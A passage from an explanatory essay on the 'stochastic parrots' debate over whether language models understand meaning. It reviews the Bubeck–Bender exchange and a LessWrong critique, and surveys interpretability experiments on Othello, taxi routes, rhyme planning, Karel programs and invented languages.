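Bubeck replied that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder". The part of the 2021 paper that introduces the parrot has a similar heading, "Coherence in the Eye of the Beholder". Bender and colleagues meant that readers supply the coherence and shouldn't credit the machine with it. Bubeck seems to have meant that people have to judge a system's understanding for themselves, by probing how deep it can go. He also suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped you understand more, rather than whether it understood anything. Most people would say a good textbook has helped them understand more, and nobody thinks textbooks understand,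 so Bender could accept the suggestion without changing her argument.

Bubeck and Bender also agreed on a good deal, according to the Computer History Museum. Bubeck said that benchmarks measure progress but do not show understanding, and Bender said that any benchmark covers only a selection of what is in the world. Both had doubts about the term "AI" and thought it unwise to treat chatbots as people. So neither would accept a new test score as the answer to the evening's question, although scores are what people outside such debates cite most often.

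Bubeck ended by saying that language models are both parrot and spark, and that understanding is a continuum. This is compatible with Bender and Koller's remark that BERT had probably learned something about meaning. If understanding comes in degrees, it would be more useful to ask which parts of it a model has than whether the model understands, but the debate's yes-or-no format gave the speakers little reason to do so.

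### Seven claims that share one name

Each of these replies refutes a claim, but people still call language models stochastic parrots. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, the critical post on LessWrong, explains this by separating seven claims that people make with the phrase. The table shows the post's verdict on each claim and whether the claim appears in the 2021 paper.

| Claim about language models | The post's verdict | In the 2021 paper? |
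|---|---|---|
| They are Markov chains over tokens | Dead | No |
| Their competence is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead | Partly, in the discussion of BERT |
| They have the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning | Ill or dead | Partly, in "haphazardly stitching together" |
| They can't really update their beliefs | Dead | No |
| They have no genuine goals | Ill | Only as a lack of communicative intent |
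| They have no accountability or social role | Caged and unkillable | Yes, in footnote 22 |
| They lack something non-computational, such as a soul | Unkillable | No |

The post calls a claim "unkillable" if no demonstration of ability could refute it. The claim about accountability is also "caged", because it is about a social role and doesn't establish that a model can't reason. The post points out that whether to let a model occupy that role is partly society's decision. The claim about a soul has nothing to do with probability or parrots, and the post says serious critics of language models don't hold it.

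Some of the post's verdicts are debatable. It calls the claim about beliefs dead mainly because of advances made after the 2021 paper, such as external storage, tool use and newer approaches that seem to remove the problem entirely. It also notes that models could already learn from their prompts when the paper came out. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, the prompt states Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities and then asks for Marie Curie's. The model often answers such questions better after seeing the examples, which suggests that it learned something from them. But Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the models of 2024 kept none of this for the next conversation. So if real belief has to last longer than one conversation, the verdict depends on the later advances, and the claim is dead only for systems that have them.

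The post says that the 2021 paper's definition describes Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and not transformers. One commenter, who mostly agrees with the post, replies that Bender and colleagues describe big steps from the old word-counting models to transformers, and so clearly knew the difference. The commenter thinks they made a weaker claim, that language models predict tokens from context, which is correct for base models but not for models with post-training.

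Part of the trouble is the term "Markov chain", which doesn't specify how a system computes its probabilities. A transformer that can read at most 1,000 tokens meets the strict definition, because nothing earlier can affect what it writes next, but it isn't a table of counts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table with a row for every possible run of 1,000 tokens would need 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with 4,699 digits. The network has to compute its probabilities in some more compact way.

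The commenter also notices that the list leaves out grounding, the connection between words and things outside language. This is a serious omission, because Bender and Koller's argument centres on grounding, which is also the source of the phrase "without any reference to meaning". None of the seven verdicts addresses their octopus thought experiment.

Finally, the commenter distinguishes descriptive claims from prescriptive ones. Before language models, a linguist could reasonably have held, as a descriptive theory, that only speakers who share a social context can use language with understanding. The commenter thinks the models have provided evidence against that theory. In the prescriptive version, no system outside such a context counts as understanding language, whatever it can do. The commenter suspects that sceptics have moved towards this version as the models have improved.

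That may be true of some sceptics. But Bender and Koller published their definition of meaning in 2020, before most of the improvements, so they didn't adopt it to dismiss them. It is also premature to say that language models have disproved the descriptive theory. They have shown that a system can produce fluent and useful text without sharing a social context, but the dispute is about whether the system understands that text.

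### Conflationary alliances

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* borrows the term "conflationary alliance" from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher. The term means a group of people who seem to agree because they use the same words, but mean different things by them. The post says that such an alliance needn't be deliberate, but that it lets a critic who has lost the argument about one version of the claim switch to another without admitting it.

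The post's own footnotes describe some of the members. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, has said the phrase is "unkind to parrots but vividly captures something real". He thinks reasoning requires explicit symbols and rules, and that networks without them will be brittle. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has used the phrase cautiously, and the post associates him with the view that systems without real accountability shouldn't make decisions on their own. For Bender, the phrase is about meaning and who is responsible for the text.

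Suppose a new model with no built-in symbols solved every unfamiliar problem it was given. Marcus would have a good reason to change his mind. The concern that the post associates with Russell would remain, and might even become more urgent, because the model's success wouldn't make anyone accountable for its decisions. Bender and Koller's argument would be unaffected if the model had trained only on text. All of them could keep using the same two words. An observer might then complain that the sceptics had changed their standard after the model met it, even if no sceptic had changed position. That complaint would be fair only if the observer could find one person who had made both the claim that the model undermined and one that it left untouched.

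People who reject the phrase can also unite around the same words while meaning different things. "It's more than a stochastic parrot" can mean that a model reasons, that it is useful, that it is dangerous, or that it will soon be smarter than any human. One of Piper's readers, who shares her frustration with the slogan, has noticed people arguing as if disproving it also proved that superintelligence is five to ten years away. Piper rejects that inference and says that someone can admit AI does more than predict the next word without becoming an "AI booster".

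### Whether it is fair to answer a slogan

The case for answering the slogans is that most people have heard them and not the arguments behind them. Few newspaper readers know how Bender and Koller define meaning, but many have read that chatbots only guess the next word. Harper published the sweeping version of that claim in a national magazine, so Piper was answering something a critic had actually said. If she had written a careful reply to the 2020 paper instead, his readers would still have the same false impression.

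Kempt and Lavie add that the phrase may do harm. People who think of language models as parrots might underestimate them and so be more vulnerable to their risks. They might also see less need for regulation.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, share this worry. They argue that a language model isn't an autonomous agent, partly because it doesn't generate its own goals and its own activity doesn't produce or sustain it, and they call it a "library-that-talks". But they also think that reducing the models to simple statistical processors leads people to disregard what the models can do, for good or ill. Neither paper has evidence of how readers react to the phrase. The effect is plausible, though, and Bender and colleagues would have reason to mind it, because they wanted the public to take the harms seriously.

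A reply to a slogan can leave unclear whose view it is answering. Barandiaran and Almendros list "stochastic parrots" among the deflationary views of language models. They then say that some of these views imply that even the problems of bias and energy use would fade if everyone treated the models as stupid machines. They quote an essay by Noam Chomsky and others for a similar conclusion, but a reader could easily think the description also applies to the 2021 paper. That paper devotes far more space to bias and energy use than to parrots, and recommends that researchers act on both problems.

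Piper is more careful for most of her column. She quotes Harper's words and says "stochastic parrot" was coined for models trained only to predict text. This is roughly right, although the 2021 paper also denied understanding to versions of BERT with further training. She goes too far only in her last sentence, where she says there are "no reasons" for her ever to hear the phrase again. Bender and colleagues used the phrase to warn about undocumented training data and about who is responsible when a chatbot gives false information, and she discusses neither in her column.

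## Experiments that bear on the original claims

Researchers have since tested some of the two papers' claims about what happens inside a language model. Most of the tests use small networks and artificial data, because it is easier to check what a network has learned about a world if the experimenter knows everything about that world. The tests can show what next-token training can produce, but they provide less evidence about what it has produced in any particular assistant.

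### Othello and the model of the world

The 2021 paper says that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the world. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello to test whether training on sequences could produce a world model. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move has to trap at least one enemy disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what is on each square.

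Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a string of tokens such as "F5 D6 C3", one for each square played. The training data did not include the board or the rules, or indicate that C4 is next to B4. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on sequences that were not in its training data.

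They then tested whether the network represented the board internally. They trained a probe, a small second network, to predict the state of each square from the first network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network.

An accurate probe isn't proof on its own because, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the probe itself might work out the board from the list of moves in the activations. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe reported that one disc had changed colour, then let the network continue. They could steer its predictions towards moves that were legal on the altered board. The list of moves hadn't changed, so the network must have been using something like a record of the board.

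Simpler probes that only take a weighted sum of the activations were wrong more than 20% of the time, and Li and colleagues concluded that the record had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found one. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. The earlier probes had tested whether the disc was black or white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, since the experimenter may have looked for it in the wrong format.

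Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report a best result of 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which here means matching a model's internal features to the board without labelled examples. This is a weaker sense of "grounding" than Bender and Koller's, because the features are matched to the layout of a board and not to anything a speaker might want to say about it.

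*MetaOthello* (2026) removes some of the disagreement by defining a world model as an internal representation that is enough to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, comes very close to meeting that definition. *MetaOthello* adds that researchers still dispute whether such networks learn causal representations or surface statistics, and it lists similar findings for chess and for language models' representations of space and time. The work on space is closest to the 2021 claim because it found that the activations of models trained on ordinary text carry information about where real places are.

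One clear counterexample refutes the claim that next-token training can't produce a model of the world, but it doesn't establish that GPT-3 was using such a model when it wrote about the Wagner group.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network can predict the next token almost perfectly without coming close to recovering the rules of the world behind its data. Perfect prediction does recover them if the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in such a world, a network that allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence also allows exactly the legal continuations of any length.

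Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A high rate of legal moves is therefore weak evidence by itself, and Li and colleagues' case depends on their probes and interventions.

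Vafa and colleagues propose two better tests. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The random program gets a perfect score on the compression test because it allows every continuation after every sequence, but it has zero recall on the distinction test.

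Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they mapped as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But the networks did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by each network's predictions, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. They also found incoherence in networks trained on Othello and logic puzzles.

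These results are compatible with the earlier Othello findings. A network might keep a record that is good enough for most journeys without fitting everything into one consistent map, just as a commuter may know two routes across a city without realising that they cross. Even an incoherent map is more than the 2021 paper allowed. But the incoherence matters to anyone relying on the network, because it causes failures in situations that the usual tests miss. The taxi networks were trained for one narrow task, so the results don't show how coherent a large assistant's map of Manhattan is.

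### Planning a rhyme

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that internal features associated with "rabbit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, which ended in that word. When they suppressed those features, the model ended the line with a different word, such as "habit".

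Piantadosi and Hill conjectured in 2022 that models do some implicit planning, and this experiment supports them. It is also evidence against the 2021 paper's claim that language models stitch text together "haphazardly", at least for this model on this task. But choosing a rhyme in advance is different from having something to tell a reader. The model had also been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the planning came from training on next-token prediction.

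### Learning what programs do

Bender and Koller imagined a model trained only on Java code that then had to execute a program. Jin and Rinard ran an experiment close to this one in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), using Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. They used five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

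Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five random grids. Each training example consisted of the five grids before and after the run, written as tokens, followed by the program. A language model with 350 million parameters learned to predict this text and had no other training. When given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked for all five 92.4% of the time.

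The training text never showed the grid partway through a program. But as the model wrote a program, probes could partly read from its activations where the robot would be after the instructions written so far, which way it would be facing and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. Again, the probe itself might have learned what the instructions do, from activations that held only the starting grids and a list of those instructions.

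To check this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations but changed what the instructions meant. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, all five instructions got new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. If the activations held only a list of instructions, a new probe should have learned the new meanings about as easily as the original ones. The scores below combine a probe's accuracy on the robot's position, direction and obstacles.

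| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small network, one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Small network, two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did best with the real meanings, which supports Jin and Rinard's conclusion that the model had learned something about what the instructions do. But the strongest probe still scored 76.1 when all the meanings were wrong, so a large part of its original score of 82.3 could come from the probe rather than the model. Jin and Rinard claim only that a statistically significant part of the score can't be explained that way.

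They also suggest that the model encodes what it "intends" to write next. A probe for the robot's state two instructions ahead scored 77.3, while a baseline that assumed no change scored 75.6. For one instruction ahead, the probe scored 79.2 and the baseline 83.9. The comparison disadvantages the probe, which has to infer the current state, whereas the baseline is given it. Even so, a lead of 1.7 points is weak evidence that the model encodes intentions.

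Jin and Rinard's experiment differs from the Java test in two ways. They supplied five pairs of sample inputs and outputs with every program, whereas Bender and Koller specified that the code would come without any. Jin and Rinard's model also writes a program to fit given results, while the Java model would have to work out the results of a given program. The experiment therefore does not test the original claim about code with no examples.

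Jin and Rinard's experiment undermines Bender and Koller's reply about unit tests, which was that a learner would need special equipment to get meaning from them. The model had no such equipment and learned from the examples by predicting tokens, as Julian Michael had argued a model could.

If we define the meaning of a Karel program as what it does to its inputs, as Bender and Koller did for Java, the model learned some meaning from text. This was possible because Karel's whole world can be written down as tokens. The result doesn't carry over to their definition of meaning for English, because English refers to physical objects, such as coconuts, that can't be written down as tokens, and because the programs were generated at random, without communicative intent.

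### Directions and colours

According to Vafa and colleagues, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed that larger language models can map ordinary words such as "north" to locations in a grid world and generalise to different layouts. Jin and Rinard cite a related 2021 finding by Abdou and others that language models' internal arrangement of colour words corresponds to a colour space based on human perception.

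Both findings fit Michael's argument about the octopus and colour words. They suggest that text carries much of the structure of these concepts, which counts against the premise that form doesn't carry enough signal, at least if "enough" allows for a little help from outside the text.

Neither finding meets Bender and Koller's definition. Patel and Pavlick wrote their grids out as text, so the model was connecting words with more text. Knowing where north is also isn't the same as recovering a speaker's intent. Someone who says "the pub is north of here" may be suggesting a drink, and a model could locate north perfectly without picking up the suggestion.

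### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The papers' best evidence that language models passed tests without understanding was Niven and Kao's finding that BERT fell to chance once the word "not" no longer predicted the answer. Bender and Koller also cite a 2019 experiment by McCoy and others, which tested whether BERT could judge if one sentence follows from another. BERT had learned to rely on overlapping words, which would lead a system to say that "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" implies "The nurse thanked the pilot". On questions designed so that relying on overlap would give the wrong answer, BERT did significantly worse than chance.

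BERT did worse than chance because it was applying a rule that gave the wrong answer. If it had merely found the new questions hard, it would have guessed and scored near chance.

Researchers have since altered tests for much stronger models. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study, changed details such as names and numbers in school maths problems. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that a strong score can fall under controlled changes. The size of the fall matters. BERT's fall to guessing meant that the cue explained nearly all of its success, whereas a small fall would mean that familiarity helped but wasn't the whole explanation. McCoy and colleagues' tests of o1-preview fit the second description, since it did worse on rare tasks only when they were also hard.

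Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that many benchmarks still don't measure what they are supposed to. They point out that Qwen3-32B, a model they tested, reportedly scores 90.9% on a revised version of a well-known test of academic knowledge but struggled with their language puzzles. That gap is some evidence for their suspicion, but it may also reflect how hard the puzzles are, since many people with excellent exam results would struggle to write sentences in an invented language made of numbers and punctuation.

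The claim about cues was true of BERT on particular tests, but it may not hold for later models, or even for BERT on other tests. Developers have since replaced o1-preview and the models that Zimmerman and colleagues used, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often the leading assistants of late 2026 rely on such cues. A critic who claims that one of them does needs to show that it fails an altered test.

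### Stories and translations in invented languages

The 2021 definition describes a language model as combining forms it has observed, according to how they usually go together. Zimmerman and colleagues tested a stronger claim, which they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, relatively superficial regularities, such as which tokens tend to occur together, can explain models' behaviour. They say they are testing a claim that people often take the phrase to imply, and aren't concerned with the term itself.

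They describe the rules of an invented language and give no examples of it. They designed the rules so that a correct answer looks very unlike normal text. If a model follows the rules, the explanation presumably has to involve the content of the instructions. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, the base model Llama 3, and Qwen3 both with and without its step-by-step "thinking" mode, and collected 50 answers from each for every rule.

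In the story tasks, the models had to write a story of about 20 sentences in response to one of three prompts. The first asked for ordinary English. The second also asked for ordinary English but listed some letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as "qw". The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models just echo the prompt, the second and third prompts should give similar results. For GPT-4o, the rare pairs made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical story after the second prompt and 57% after the third.

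Another task was to add an irrelevant verb to every verb in a story and mark it with the ending "-qw". A second version of the instructions required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning. All the models then used less similar verbs but marked fewer of them correctly.

The translation tasks were much harder. Each combined about 15 or more rules about vocabulary, tense, word order and family relationships. In one of them, the answer had to be written mostly in numbers and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with thinking occasionally matched the answer key exactly. On the task with numbers and punctuation, its typical answer had a similarity of 0.65 to the correct one, on a scale where 1 is identical. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

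Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They can't check the private training data of commercial models, but Qwen is very unlikely to have memorised these translations.

This is good evidence that some language models can use the content of an instruction to produce text unlike anything in their training data. It counts against the view that models only copy or only follow common word sequences, but it is less decisive about the claims in the 2021 paper.

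Four of the five set-ups involved post-training, which teaches models to follow instructions. Llama, the only base model, did worst. It followed the verb rules to some extent, but in the story tasks its use of rare pairs didn't differ reliably between the second and third prompts. Zimmerman and colleagues still say that the hypothesis is inadequate "even for base-model LLMs", which is a confident conclusion to draw from Llama's results.

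The hypothesis is also hard to define precisely. The researchers accept that almost everything in their study counts as pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough. They also accept that no clear boundary separates superficial patterns from abstract ones, so a defender of the hypothesis could keep moving it.

One of their supporting arguments may even support the opposite conclusion. They say that models did worse on harder rules, and take this as a sign that the models were working with meaning. But they also notice that the order of difficulty roughly matches the number of tokens in the correct answers, which is a fact about form, and unfamiliar strings might simply be harder to write.

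Zimmerman and colleagues use "meaning" for the content of an instruction, as shown by its effect on the output. They explicitly don't claim human-like understanding or even reasoning, so a critic could accept all their results and still say that the model has no link to anything outside language. The results also don't refute the 2021 claim about recombination, because that claim sets no minimum size for the pieces. A model's proof of a new theorem wouldn't refute it either, even if a computer had checked every step.

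### Whether current training is still form only

Bender and Koller's argument covers systems trained only on string prediction. Developers train current assistants on other things too, and each addition bears differently on that restriction.

Images are the clearest case of training data that isn't just form. They reach a network as numbers, much as text does, but form in Bender and Koller's sense belongs to language, and a photograph of a dog isn't language. Captioned photographs also supply the link between words and pictures that was missing from their example with English text and separate photographs. Bender and Koller had already allowed that a model could learn meaning from such data, but only as far as the data represents communicative intent. A model can learn something from a caption about what its writer wanted to point out, but probably little about why.

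Human ratings are closer to communicative intent. Raters who prefer one answer to another are often judging whether it gave the user what the user wanted, so their preferences carry information about how a request relates to its purpose. The signal is crude, though, because a single preference doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected answer, and raters may reward an answer for sounding confident.

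Checkable rewards differ in what they depend on. If a program checks a model's answer to an arithmetic problem against the correct answer, 42, the model learns whether its string was right, but everything involved is still symbols. If the program runs the model's code and reports whether it works, the reward depends on what the code does. In the Java test, the model gets no information about what code does, so a model trained with this second kind of reward no longer meets the test's conditions.

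Written examples of good answers add the least to a base model's training, because a model given only these is still predicting strings, even if the strings are now conversations.

The leading assistants therefore don't meet the condition "trained only on form", so Bender and Koller's argument doesn't show that they have failed to learn meaning. That doesn't mean they have learned it. Anyone who wants to extend the argument to assistants, or dismiss it, has to show whether images, ratings and rewards add enough contact with the world, and nobody has measured how much is enough for language as a whole.

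Many base models nearly meet the condition, though even their training text usually includes code with unit tests. The argument still applies to these models in its original form, and it remains open to doubts about how much text can convey.

### What these experiments can't settle

None of these experiments tests whether a language model has communicative intent. Probes can show that a network represents a board, a robot's position or a rhyme it is about to use, but not that it is trying to communicate. For example, Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on random legal moves, so it represented the board in detail but was never trained to win. An observer who saw it play a clever-looking move might well have thought it had a plan.

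The observer's mistake illustrates the claim that readers supply coherence themselves. Probes can't refute this claim either, because even if a model had rich internal representations, readers would still fill in beliefs and motives, though some of what they filled in might then be correct.

Accountability depends instead on what companies and courts do. Someone can reject the strong parrot hypothesis and still have this kind of concern. Zimmerman, the first author of the study with invented languages, agrees with Gebru and Bender that some of the framing around recent AI serves political and financial interests and harms other people.

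| Claim | Best evidence | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's text draws on no model of the world | Li and colleagues found and altered a board inside a network; Vafa and colleagues found incoherent street maps | Too strong as a general claim; how coherent such models are in large assistants is open |
| Text alone can't teach what programs do | Jin and Rinard's model learned partly what instructions do from text with inputs and outputs | Doubtful if the text includes such examples; not tested here for code without them |
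| Text alone can't teach meaning in Bender and Koller's sense | Patel and Pavlick on directions; Abdou and others on colours | Open; text carries much of the structure, but neither study tests communicative intent |
| Models pass tests by using spurious cues | Niven and Kao's altered test for BERT | True of BERT on that test; needs new evidence for each later model |
| Models only copy or follow common word sequences (a later, stronger claim) | Zimmerman and colleagues' invented languages | Refuted for some models with post-training; weaker evidence for base models |
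| Models recombine forms they have observed | The definition of a language model | Impossible to refute if the pieces can be single characters |
| Current assistants are trained only on form | Training on images, human ratings and the results of running code | False of the leading assistants |
| There is no communicative intent behind the text | None of these experiments tests it | Unresolved |
| Nobody is accountable for the text | The conduct of companies and courts | Varies from case to case |
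| Readers supply the coherence | Research on conversation and on how people treat computers | Well supported, whatever models turn out to contain |
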